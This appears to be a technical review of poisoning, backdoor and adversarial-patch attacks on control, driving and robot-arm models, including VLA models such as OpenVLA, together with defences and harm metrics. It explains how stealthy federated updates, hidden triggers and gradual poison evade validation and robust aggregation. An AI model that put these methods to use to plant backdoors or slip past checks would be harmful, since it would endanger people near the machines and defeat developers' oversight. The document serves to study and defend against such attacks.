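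If the motor has a limit, the attacker also has some influence over how the plant fails, through the sign of δ. Suppose u in the example must stay between −1 and 1. With δ = 2, the controller overcorrects, and the state eventually swings between about 0.56 and −0.56 while the motor runs at full strength in alternating directions. With δ = −2, the apparent a is −1.2, so the designer picks a positive gain, which pushes the state away from zero until it settles at 5 or −5, about nine times as far from zero as in the first case. If the plant is the unstable pole from the second section, with a = 1.1, a shift of −2 makes the pole fall. All these cases count as instability under the theorem, which assumes a linear plant without limits, but the physical consequences range from worn bearings to a toppled machine.

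### What the attacker needs

The theorem assumes three conditions. First, the attacker can write to the data during recording, transmission or storage, and can falsify nearly every sample. The attack does not alter the inputs, because the designer chose them and might notice. Second, the designer measures the full state, which is uncommon in plants where some quantities are difficult to sense. Third, the designer accepts whatever plant the data describe. Engineers often have at least a rough idea of how a plant behaves, and one who knows that a tank cools by itself should be suspicious of data in which its temperature deviations triple every minute.

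The simplest version of the attack also leaves a contradiction in the data. In a continuous run, the state after one step is the state before the next, but the table above gives 2.8 for the former and 0.8 for the latter. Comparing the two values would reveal the contradiction, unless the recording consists of separate one-step experiments. Digge and colleagues give a second construction that avoids this by producing data consistent with a single trajectory.

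A check on physical bounds can catch that second version. If the real plant is stable, a shift of 2 or more always makes the apparent plant unstable, and a consistent record of an unstable plant tends to grow. With a = 2.8 and no input, a state of 1 would exceed 29,000 after ten steps. In the reactor simulation, the falsified record did grow exponentially. A bounds check is less reliable if the real plant is unstable. For the pole, a shift of −2 gives an apparent a of −0.9, and the false record stays small. But it would show the pole jumping from one side to the other at every reading, which an engineer might recognise as physically impossible.

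### Statistical checks on the data

Russo examines which statistical tests can detect poisoning. Most use residuals, the differences between the recorded states and those the best-fitting linear model predicts. He proves that an attack unrelated to the plant's random noise can't reduce the expected size of the residuals, and usually increases it. A designer who knows roughly how noisy the plant is can therefore test whether the residuals are too large. Other tests check whether successive residuals are correlated, and whether the recorded inputs help to predict the states.

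The last test detects an attack that a check of the inputs alone would miss. In one example, the attacker replaced the recorded inputs with other random numbers from the same distribution. The false inputs had no relation to the plant's response, so the estimate of b tended towards zero. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic fell from about 233 to 0.15.

The residual test also detected a simple untargeted attack on a four-state plant, even when the changes were small. Russo then designed an attack that limited the change in each test statistic to a chosen percentage. With a limit of 5%, the estimate of A was wrong by about 2 on average, and the tests showed no anomaly. He measured only the error in the estimate and didn't test whether a controller based on it would be unstable.

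Residual tests can't detect the simplest version of Digge and colleagues' attack either. Adding δ times the earlier state to the later one changes the fitted A by exactly δI and leaves every residual unchanged, with or without noise. A defender could detect the attack only by noticing that successive steps contradict each other or by using outside knowledge of the plant.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that no method can reliably detect arbitrary poisoning from the dataset alone, because a false recording of one plant can be identical to a true recording of another. This holds even if the designer knows that the attacker corrupted only a few sensors' records. But a designer who already has a model of how the sensors relate to the plant can use redundant sensors to find the false ones.

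### New measurements and staged commissioning

An independent experiment supplies the information the stored data lack. In the scalar example, one step with no input is enough. According to the false data, a state of 1 will become 2.8, but in the real plant it becomes 0.8. The new measurement must not pass through the storage the attacker controls.

Engineers can also commission a controller in stages, starting with small deviations, a weak motor and a person ready to switch it off. The theorem implies that such a trial would work well against this attack, because deviations in every direction grow. With an eigenvalue of −1.7, a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 within nine steps. But the theorem guarantees only that each eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, so growth could be much slower. At 1.01, a deviation takes about 70 steps to double, and a short trial might not reveal the growth.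 A trial also gives no protection if the software later recomputes the gain from new data without supervision.

### Rebuilding the recording

Shinohara and colleagues propose a controller that uses clean measurements to repair the poisoned data while it operates. It is a version of data-enabled predictive control, which predicts the plant's future behavior directly from recorded data and chooses inputs that keep the plant within set limits. Some of the recorded outputs are in protected storage, and the attacker may have altered the rest in any way.

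The controller starts with only the protected records and adds a tiny random signal to its inputs. Once it has enough new measurements, it computes how the unprotected outputs depend on the inputs and the protected outputs. It uses this relation to reconstruct the original recording, then continues with the full dataset.

Shinohara and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated pendulum on a cart, with the recorded cart speed unprotected. The ordinary method became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that never used the speed data stayed stable but broke the speed limit. The new method broke the limit briefly at the start and then kept to it. The brief violation is hard to avoid because, as they prove, unprotected data can't improve any worst-case guarantee or certify a hard limit on an output whose records are unprotected. They therefore advise protecting the records of every output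 that has a safety limit.

The method assumes a noise-free plant, protected sensors that reveal the whole state, and clean measurements during operation. An attacker who can also falsify live sensor readings would defeat the reconstruction. None of the four studies tested its attack or defence on a physical machine, so it is unclear how often poisoned data would get past the checks engineers already make before switching a controller on.

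## How far can poisoned training data degrade perception and driving models?

Poisoned training data usually make a neural network worse without making it useless. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, adding 3% poisoned images lowered the accuracy of deep image classifiers by about 1 to 14 percentage points. An attacker who can send changes to the model itself, as a malicious car could in federated learning, may do far more damage. Developers can detect a general loss of accuracy fairly easily with clean test data, but they don't always have such data or examine the results in enough detail.

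### Two nested optimisation problems

The first section described indiscriminate poisoning as a bilevel problem, which is difficult because the attacker has to anticipate the result of the developer's own training. Let D be the clean training data, V a clean validation set, P the poisoned examples and w the network's parameters. The attacker's problem is then

maximise L(V, w*) over P, where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w).

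Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) show how much this difficulty limits an attacker in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. An older method, which optimises poisoned images one at a time, ran for 2,153 hours against a small digit-recognition network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. They trained a second network to produce all the poisoned images together, which took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Their attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the test data, and leaves every label unchanged.

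A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) presented a stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They alter a trained network directly to get a bad set of parameters, then construct poisoned images that lead training towards those parameters. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the number of poisoned images equals 3% of the number of clean ones.

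| Network and images | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, small photographs in more classes (TinyImageNet) | 66.7% | – | 4.4 | 13.2 |

ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points of accuracy, so its error rate rose from about 5% of images to 19%. Simply flipping labels had almost no effect on either network that Lu and colleagues tested this way.

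Part of the 2023 attack's strength came from images that a simple check would reject. When Lu and colleagues limited the poison to the range of values in the clean data, the digit network lost 5.9 points instead of 9.6. A filter that removes suspicious training examples reduced the drop further, to 4.4.

None of these experiments used driving data. Two older attacks became less effective as the training set grew, so a large collection of road images might be harder to poison. But Lu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing attacks were poorly optimised, and stronger ones may be possible. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests only simple models, such as logistic regression and random forests, so it doesn't update the figures for deep networks.

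### Why numerical outputs may be easier to poison

Each training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and training settles where the average pull, the gradient, is zero. To make training settle at a bad set of parameters, the poison must cancel the pull of the clean data there:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0.

Here g is the average gradient at the bad parameters, and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If ε is 0.03, the average gradient of the poisoned examples must be about 33 times as large as that of the clean ones and point in the opposite direction.

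For common classifiers, poisoned data can exert only a limited pull in the direction an attacker needs. Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker often cannot produce a given bad classifier unless ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean data, exceeds a threshold. They estimate the threshold at 1.29 for the bad version of ResNet-18, so the attacker would need more poisoned images than clean ones. Smaller amounts of poison can still do harm. The bad version had lost 21.7 points of accuracy, and 3% poison lowered accuracy by 13.7 points without reproducing that version.

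Least-squares regression, which fits numbers such as steering angles, has no such threshold if the attacker can add examples with arbitrary labels. Suppose a model always outputs the same angle, which training sets to the average of the labels. With 999 correct labels of 0 degrees, a single false label of 5,000 degrees moves the output to 5 degrees. A range check on labels greatly reduces this effect. If the software rejects labels above 30 degrees, one false label can move the output by only 0.03 degrees, and about a sixth of the labels would have to be false to move it to 5 degrees.

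### When validation reveals the damage

An accuracy loss of 5 or 14 points would be noticeable in an ordinary test, because with 10,000 clean test images, the sampling error for a measured accuracy of 95% is only about 0.4 points either way. Cinà and colleagues expect most indiscriminate attacks to fail when a company outsources training and then tests the model on data the supplier has never seen.

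The developer must also know what accuracy to expect. Someone who trains ResNet-34 on a new dataset and gets 53% might conclude that the task is hard, without suspecting that clean data would have given 67%.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on rare inputs. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) demonstrates this on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, where trucks make up about 3% of the training examples. The attacker changed 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, from truck to car. The classifier then misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The unchanged accuracy is a little odd, since misclassifying that many trucks could have lowered it by up to 2.9 points. Perhaps the original classifier already recognised few trucks.

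That attack was targeted, but the same arithmetic applies to any failure confined to a rare class. The most dangerous situations may make up much less than 3% of driving data. If one test image in 2,000 shows a child running into the road, a model that misses every such child loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. An untargeted attacker who maximises the average loss has little reason to confine the damage to such images, so the insensitivity of validation accuracy to rare failures mostly helps attackers who choose where the model fails.

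Validation can also fail because the test data are poisoned. Developers often split one dataset into training and test sets, so the poison can end up in both. Random wrong labels in the test set make a good model look bad, which might raise suspicion. Consistent errors are harder to notice. If falsified position data make every recorded path drift slightly to the left, a model that learns this drift will match the test paths, and its measured error will stay low.

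Continual retraining can also hide poisoning if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a model every week and accepts a drop of up to 0.5 points in its test score. Poison that lowers the score by 0.3 points a week passes every check, and after 20 weeks the model has lost 6 points. Comparing each version with the original model on a fixed, clean test set would reveal the decline.

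Cinà and colleagues mention poisoning that makes a model run slower or use more power without reducing its accuracy, so accuracy tests would also miss it. This could be serious in a vehicle, judging by the crashes in the latency experiments.

### When cars train the model together

In each round of federated learning, some cars train the server's current model on their own recordings and send back the changes to its parameters. The server then adds the average change to the model. The recordings never leave the cars, so the server can't inspect them, and a malicious car can send back any numbers.

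A model is much easier to damage by changing its parameters directly than by poisoning its training data, as the digit network shows. The network lost 1.1 points when poisoned data changed its parameters by 74%, but 24.8 points when Lu and colleagues changed them directly by 50%. Averaging dilutes a single client's changes, but an attacker can compensate by sending larger ones unless the server limits their size.

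In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that predicts a car's path from a camera image. They simulated 40 cars, 4 of them malicious, over 30 rounds. The server picked 10 cars at random each round, so between zero and four of them could be malicious.

FLStealth is an untargeted attack designed to look like honest training. Each malicious car first trains an honest model, then searches for a second one that stays numerically close to the first but increases the prediction error as much as possible. The attack doesn't aim for any particular wrong path.

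The researchers tested eight defences, most of them forms of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates. The table includes five of the eight:

- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours.
- Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest updates before averaging.
- FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server has trained on its own clean data.
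- Loss Defense tests the clients' models on clean images held by the server and excludes the four with the worst effect on the error.
- LossFusion runs Loss Defense and a related method separately and keeps whichever resulting model has the lower error on the server's images.

The numbers below are average prediction errors on test images over the last ten rounds. The paper refers to five untargeted attacks, but its results table lists four.

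| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Loss Defense | LossFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| False paths in training data | 7.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Gradient ascent (train to increase error) | 250 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Shuffled parameters | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| FLStealth | 342 billion | 4.7 | 3.3 million | 484 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

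FLStealth got past the defences that compare updates with one another or with the server's own update, because it was designed to resemble honest training. It failed against Loss Defense, which measures average error on clean data, because an untargeted attack has to raise that error. Garg and colleagues note that a milder version would be more likely to get through but would do less damage.

FLStealth may not have succeeded in every run, because each figure is the mean of ten runs and a single run with an error of about 4,800 could account for the 484. A model that predicts paths this badly would fail even the simplest test before release. The rise from 3.5 to 4.7 under Multi-Krum might be more dangerous in practice, because a developer without a clean baseline could overlook it.

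The experiment favoured the defences in some ways. The researchers configured them with the true number of malicious cars, and the loss-based defences need clean data on the server. The researchers also distributed the images among the cars at random. Real cars drive on different roads, so honest updates would differ more and malicious ones might be harder to recognise.

### A backdoor under the same defences

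Garg and colleagues also used the four malicious cars to plant a backdoor. The cars added a red square to 30% of their images and changed the end of the correct path in those images into a right turn. The attack was targeted because the attacker chose the trigger and the resulting movement.

On ordinary images, the error stayed between 2.9 and 3.3 with or without a defence, so a validation test would have shown nothing wrong. With the square present, the error rose by 0.06 under Multi-Krum, about 0.2 under Loss Defense and LossFusion, and 0.39 under FLTrust. These increases are small partly because the attack moved only the last 5 of the path's 17 points. The results don't show how much a red square disturbs an unpoisoned model, so the backdoor may not explain the whole increase.

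The paper is inconsistent about whether the defences worked. It first describes Loss Defense and LossFusion as effective, then concludes that no existing defence countered the backdoor. Two observations support the second conclusion. Multi-Krum had the smallest difference in error, but when the researchers looked at the predicted paths, the paths still followed the attacker's plan. And in a photograph of a person holding up a screen with the square on it, a model trained with LossFusion predicted a path to the right, away from the intended direction. This was only one scene, but it shows why a small average error is weak evidence that a defence has stopped a backdoor.

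Backdoors can also leave accuracy on clean inputs unchanged outside federated learning. In experiments on very small models, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports no loss of clean accuracy with 1%, 2% or 5% poisoned data. With 5% poison and the strongest trigger, the backdoor worked on 92% of triggered inputs in a synthetic dataset, while clean accuracy remained 93%. The difference in visibility between backdoors and untargeted poisoning matters for how defenders rank the two threats.

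### How many cars would the attacker need?

Four malicious cars make up 10% of a fleet of 40, but an attacker would need 100,000 cars to reach the same share of a fleet of a million. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) argues similarly that federated learning in production resists untargeted poisoning much better than experiments suggest, because an attacker can't realistically control a large share of the clients.

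In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) accept that compromising a large share of genuine clients is too expensive, so their attack, PoisonedFL, adds fake clients instead. They point out that if a model is trained on smartphones, an attacker can simulate the phones on a laptop.

PoisonedFL also corrects a weakness of earlier attacks, which often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so their effects partly cancelled. In a test with one fake client for every five genuine ones, two earlier attacks reversed the direction of more than a third of their changes per round for much of the training. PoisonedFL picks a random direction and keeps to it, so the small changes that survive the defences add up. Xie and colleagues report that the attack defeated eight defences on five benchmark datasets, in many cases reducing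 the model to random guessing.

This reply is more convincing for phones than for cars. A manufacturer knows how many cars it has sold and could require each one to prove its identity with a key stored in its hardware. A model reduced to random guessing would also fail a test before release. Xie and colleagues expect the operator to eventually abandon such a model, and they call this denial of service. For a fleet, this probably means that the update never reaches the cars, which is expensive but doesn't cause a crash. The danger would be much greater if the server sent each new model to the cars without testing it.

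### A chosen trigger and an arbitrary movement

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that is partly untargeted, although the paper calls it targeted. The attacker chooses the trigger, such as a red mug in the camera's view, but not what the robot does when the mug appears.

The attacker controls the training of a VLA model, for example as an outside company that trains it for a customer. In the first stage, the attacker alters the part of the model that processes images so that ordinary images produce nearly the same internal signals as before, while images with the trigger produce very different ones. In the second stage, the attacker freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns to handle the unusual signals, so the trigger leads to incoherent movements.

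The researchers tested the attack on OpenVLA, the model from the patch experiments, in four groups of simulated tasks. They used three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the poisoned models completed 93% to 100% of tasks, about as many as clean models. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% in the other two. Clean models still completed at least 93% with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone didn't cause the failures.

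Two simpler poisoning methods, one of which paired triggered images with random movements, made the robot fail every task with or without the trigger. These methods were in effect indiscriminate poisoning, and a single test run would have exposed them. The total failure may also mean that the researchers hadn't tuned these comparison methods well.

A validation test without the trigger can't detect the BadVLA backdoor. The error it causes is arbitrary, but the attacker can choose when it happens, such as when the robot is close to a person or carrying something heavy. As with the patch attacks, the task success rate doesn't measure how dangerous the movements were.

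### Guaranteed limits on the steering error

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's error under any permitted poisoning. Testing known attacks can't establish such a limit, because a worse attack might exist. At each training step, the method computes the smallest and largest change that poisoned data could cause in each parameter. This gives a range for each parameter, and together the ranges contain every model that the permitted attacks could produce. The method then calculates the error limit from these ranges.

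They applied the method to a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained the network on trusted videos, then adjusted only its final layers on a new video with difficult lighting. The attacker could change up to n steering labels in the new video, each by at most ν. The certified limit on the mean squared error rises with n, at a rate that depends strongly on ν. This fits the regression example above, where a few labels can do great damage if nothing limits their size. The guarantee is valid only if the developer can enforce ν, for example by comparing each label with an independent sensor.

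The true worst case may be much smaller than the certified limit. In a toy problem with ten parameters, the fast method used for steering produced parameter ranges about 22 times as wide, in total, as an exact calculation, but took about 2 seconds instead of 54 minutes. Sosnin and colleagues also found that larger models weaken the guarantees and larger training batches strengthen them. In a test on medical images, again with only the final layer adjusted, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of the 3,000 new images in each batch could have false labels.

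A limit on the mean squared error doesn't rule out a large error at one moment. An average of 1 square degree over 1,000 frames could come from an error of more than 31 degrees in one frame and none in the others. The parameter ranges can also give a range for the steering angle in each frame. This would be more useful to a control engineer, because it limits the error that reaches the control loop, as |e|max does in the second section. But it applies only to the images the developer has checked, and a car that steers slightly differently will soon see other images.

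## How should the harm of an untargeted attack be measured?

The best way to measure the harm of an untargeted attack is to compare how the whole machine behaves with and without the attack. An untargeted attacker has no chosen outcome to count, so the researcher has to decide which errors matter and how much. Six kinds of measure are in use or worth using, ranging from measures of the model's output to measures of injury to people.

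| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Outputs that are wrong, or wrong by more than a threshold | Whether the machine moves differently |
| Action deviation | Distance between the commanded movement and the correct one | Direction, timing and what is nearby |
| Task failure | Runs in which the machine doesn't finish its job | Whether it failed safely |
| Safety-limit violation | Steps or runs beyond a limit, such as a speed limit | How far beyond, and whether the machine hit anything |
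| Collision | Runs with physical contact | Impact speed, and what the machine hit |
| Severity | Injury or damage from each event | Near misses |

The later measures are closer to harm, but they count rarer events, so they require more runs. A study that counted only serious injuries would usually find none and provide little information.

### Action deviation

Wang and colleagues, who attacked the robot-arm model OpenVLA with patches, propose a measure called Normalized Action Discrepancy (NAD). It divides the error in each movement value by the largest error possible from the correct value, then averages the results. Let aᵢ be the correct value, âᵢ the value under attack, and I the number of values the attack aims at. Then

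NAD = (1/I) · Σ |âᵢ − aᵢ| / max(aᵢ − aᵢ^min, aᵢ^max − aᵢ),

where aᵢ^min and aᵢ^max are the ends of the range.

Suppose a value can lie between −0.9 and 0.9. If the correct value is 0 and the attack changes it to 0.1, the NAD is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. If the correct value is 0.6 and the attack changes it to 0.7, the NAD is 0.1/1.5, or 7%, although the physical error is the same. NAD also doesn't measure the direction of an error. An error of 0.1 followed by one of −0.1 gives the same NAD as two errors of 0.1, but only the repeated error moves the arm steadily off course.

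A higher NAD therefore doesn't guarantee more failures. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, plain misclassification had an NAD of 11.4% and a failure rate of 99.5%, while the position-aware attack had an NAD of 14.5% and a failure rate of 89.7%. With patches made on the original model, plain misclassification again had the lower NAD (23.8% against 26.9%) and the higher failure rate (78.8% against 70.7%). One likely reason is that the researchers seem to have computed NAD on recorded data, where an error doesn't change the next image, but counted failures in complete runs.

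### Task failure, and whether the attacker steered it

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked OpenVLA and a second VLA model, π0-FAST, with patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their attack is targeted, since it tries to make the arm perform a chosen action such as holding still. But their attack success rate (ASR) counts any unfinished task:

ASR = failed runs / all runs.

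Like the failure rate in the earlier patch experiments, this doesn't distinguish a frozen arm from a thrashing one. They therefore add attack precision (AP), the share of steps in which the arm performs the chosen action, averaged over N runs:

AP = (1/N) · Σ (steps matching the chosen action / all steps in the run).

If the attacker wants the arm to freeze and it holds still for 90 of 100 steps, AP for that run is 0.9. If the arm thrashes and happens to be still for 5 steps, AP is 0.05. A high ASR with a low AP indicates disruption, while high values of both suggest steering. AP also needs a baseline, because an unattacked arm sometimes holds still, for example while its gripper closes.

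AP can be useful even when the attacker isn't aiming for a particular action. After the attack, a researcher could compute it for several outcomes, such as stopping or moving at full speed, to learn which kind of failure the attack tends to cause.

### Safety violations in runs that end early

The usual measure of harm in safe reinforcement learning is an episode's cost, which equals the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. A run of 1,000 steps with a 5% violation rate has a cost of 50. If a stronger attack raises the rate to 20% but crashes the robot after 100 steps, the cost falls to 20.

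Fan and colleagues saw this effect in the simulated circling drone. As the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the violation rate rose from 0.092 to 0.264 per step, and the share of flights that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Yet the average total cost per flight was 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 and only 43.2 at 0.10. Someone who looked only at this figure might conclude the larger budget was less dangerous.

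Omissions from the cost can matter even more. In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive experiment, the cost counted only steps above the speed limit. Collisions and departures from the road ended the run and added nothing to the cost, so a car that crashed at once would have had a lower cost than one that drove slightly too fast throughout. In their other simulated tasks, small and large excesses count equally toward the cost.

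For the real wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues treated every step not driven after leaving the track as a violation:

cost = (violating steps + undriven steps) / 300.

The average was 65.2% under their attack and 9.0% without one. This measure removes the reward for crashing early but merges two kinds of failure. A value of 65% could come from a robot that left the track after a third of the run, or from one that finished the run but broke a limit for two thirds of it. The 9.0% is partly an artefact of how the researchers set the limit on the rate of turn. They chose the level that the unattacked robot exceeded in 5% of its steps, so normal driving was bound to include some violations.

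### Collisions and their severity

A collision rate depends on its denominator. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of collisions by the number of scenes in which the planner found a path. Their safe driving rate covers all scenes, so

safe driving rate = planning success rate × (1 − collision rate).

When a car using the Stereo R-CNN detector moved into the left lane, a patch at a random position reduced its collision rate from 3.1% to 1.9% and its safe driving rate from 87.0% to 68.9%. Both rates fell because the planner found a path in 70.3% of scenes instead of 89.8%. The number of collisions across all 600 scenes also fell, from about 17 to 8. Whether the attack made driving more dangerous depends on what the car does when the planner finds no path, which the study didn't simulate.

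Collisions also differ in severity. A car at 50 km/h has four times the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h, and hitting a person is worse than hitting a traffic cone. Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on scales such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A simulation may be unable to predict injuries, but it can record the impact speed and what the machine hit. For runs without a collision, it can record the closest distance to another object, which separates near misses from runs with a wide safety margin.

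### Time to failure and recovery

Time to failure is the time from the start of the attack to the first violation, collision or other stated failure. It determines how long a monitor has to detect the attack and trigger a safe stop. Under Fan and colleagues' attack, the wheeled robot's median survival was 93 steps. It was 35 steps under an attack with twice the budget and access to the robot's policy.

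A run that ends without a failure shows only that any failure would have come later. Leaving such runs out, or recording their length as the time to failure, makes the attack look faster than it is. A survival curve, which gives the share of runs still free of failure at each moment, takes these runs into account.

For recovery, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, propose the formula

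recovery rate = successful recoveries / failure events.

Four models were tested on a cheap tabletop arm, without any attack, in 20 runs of each of four tasks. A failure event could be dropping a pen, and recovery meant returning to a valid state and resuming progress. Recovery varied substantially between the models.

A system with a higher recovery rate can still complete fewer tasks. Suppose one robot arm drops an object once in 20 runs and doesn't recover, while another drops objects 40 times in 20 runs and recovers 36 times. The first has a recovery rate of 0% and the second 90%, but the first may have completed 19 tasks and the second only 16. Evaluations should therefore report the number of failure events along with the recovery rate.

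An attack study also has to distinguish recovery during the attack from recovery after it. When Han and colleagues showed a printed patch to a real Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket, the arm froze. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. This demonstration covered only one task, so it gives no recovery rate, but it shows that the error can end when the attack does.

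Yu and Qiu also assign each failed run one main failure type: an unstable grasp, a repeated movement without progress, an incorrect estimate of the task's state, or poor alignment. This is particularly useful for untargeted attacks, because nobody chose the failure in advance. But the categories don't measure how much harm a failure causes, since a dropped pen and a dropped knife would both count as an unstable grasp.

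### Expected harm

A single figure for harm has to combine how often errors occur with what they lead to. Let s be a situation, such as a pedestrian in the road ahead, and e an error, such as failing to detect that pedestrian. The expected harm of an attack is

H = Σ P(s) · P(e | s) · P(hazard | e, s) · severity(e, s),

with the sum taken over all situations and errors. P(e | s) is the probability of the error under attack, and P(hazard | e, s) is the probability that the error leads to a hazardous event, such as a collision, in that situation. Subtracting the same sum for the unattacked machine gives the harm the attack adds.

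The following example uses invented numbers for a car that passes an adversarial patch. Attack A makes the car detect objects that aren't there, and attack B makes it miss pedestrians. For simplicity, each attack causes a hazard in only one situation.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Another car close behind: 0.2 | Pedestrian ahead: 0.02 |
| Probability of the error | 0.9 | 0.05 |
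| Probability of a collision after the error | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm per pass | 0.0036 | 0.05 |

Attack A causes its error 18 times as often as attack B causes its own, but B does about 14 times as much expected harm. The ranking depends on the severity weights, which are partly a value judgement. If hitting the pedestrian counted as only seven times as bad as the rear-end collision, A would be slightly worse.

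P(hazard | e, s) is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on feedback, timing and the rest of the machine. In a closed loop, e should also stand for a sequence of errors, since missing one frame has a very different effect from missing a hundred in a row. P(s) is also uncertain, because an attacker can choose where to attack. If attacker B puts the patch at a crossing where half of the passing cars meet a pedestrian, the expected harm rises from 0.05 to 1.25.

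### The worst case

A reachable set contains every state the machine could enter under some attack within a given budget. If none of these states is unsafe, no attack within that budget can cause a violation, whatever its timing.

In the pole example from the second section, sensor errors of at most 0.1 degrees can tilt the firm controller's pole by up to 0.06 degrees after one step, 0.09 after two and 0.105 after three, approaching a limit of 0.12. The gentle controller's limit is 0.30 degrees. If any tilt beyond 0.2 degrees is unsafe, the firm controller is safe against every such attack. The gentle controller's reachable set first includes unsafe states at step 22, so its shortest possible time to failure is 22 steps.

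For a neural network in a car, computing the exact set of states reachable under attack is usually impossible. Researchers can instead calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, or run attacks and record which states they reach. The first method may raise false alarms, as with the very loose certified limits on the poisoned steering model, and the second may miss the worst attack. If the larger set includes an unsafe state but no known attack reaches one, it remains unknown whether any attack could.

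A reachable set contains the states an attack could drive the system into, but not how likely each one is. An untargeted attacker who maximises the model's loss without knowledge of the plant will probably do more harm than random errors but less than the worst case. Expected harm is a more informative measure for that attacker, while the reachable set is more informative for an attacker who has studied the plant.

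### What happens without the attack

Learned policies also fail when nobody attacks them, so their failure rate under attack means little without controls. Han and colleagues' results show how much a control can change the interpretation of that rate. Their harmless patch is an ordinary, unoptimised picture, and the older attack is a black-box version of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack.

| Condition | Failed runs, OpenVLA | Failed runs, π0-FAST |
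|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Older black-box attack | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| New black-box attack | 86.0% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, the older attack had a success rate of 42.3%, only 2.8 percentage points above the harmless patch's rate. In a second test, with patches made on a model trained on real-world data, its rate was 39.3%, slightly below the harmless patch's. Nearly all of its apparent success came from ordinary failures and from putting a picture in the robot's view. The new attack had a much larger effect than the older one.

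To compare machines with different baselines, one can estimate the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack spoils. If p₀ is the failure rate in the control condition and p₁ the rate under attack, this share is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

With the harmless patch as the control, the formula gives about 5% for the older attack on OpenVLA and 77% for the new one. It assumes that the attack never makes a run succeed that would otherwise have failed.

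The results of a random-noise control should also be broken down by task, because an average over all tasks can hide a weakness in one of them. Wang and colleagues' noise patch raised the average failure rate slightly, and about 70% of that increase came from one of the four task groups, where failures rose from 15.3% to 28.8%.

Noise within the same budget can still be weaker than the attack. An optimised perturbation often changes every number by the full ε, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε changes each by half as much on average. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested noise that changed every number by the full ε, and on the real robot they matched the noise's total energy to that of the perturbation as well.

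They added another control to separate the effect of knowing which states are dangerous from the effect of optimisation in general. They trained their danger score on shuffled labels, so that it could no longer distinguish safe from dangerous states, and ran an otherwise identical attack with access to the policy. For the circling car, the cost was 39.1 under noise, 52.8 with the shuffled score and 100.7 with the real one. Much of the harm therefore required information about which states were dangerous.

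A baseline should also measure failures caused by the parts of the system that aren't under attack. When Zhang and colleagues gave their planner perfect information about the surrounding objects, it found a safe path into the right lane in only 85.2% of scenes. That fell to 82.1% with Stereo R-CNN's detections and to 65.9% with a randomly placed patch. So roughly 15 percentage points of the failures came from the planner and the scenes, 3 from the detector and 16 from the attack.

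### What zero failures can show

If a machine fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no failures occur in 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%. With none in 30 runs, it is about 9.5%, and for a larger number of runs n, it is close to 3/n. The stop-sign study found a violation rate of 0% in ten runs at each speed, which is compatible with a true rate of about one in four at any one speed. Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise at the smaller budget, which gives an upper bound of 45%.

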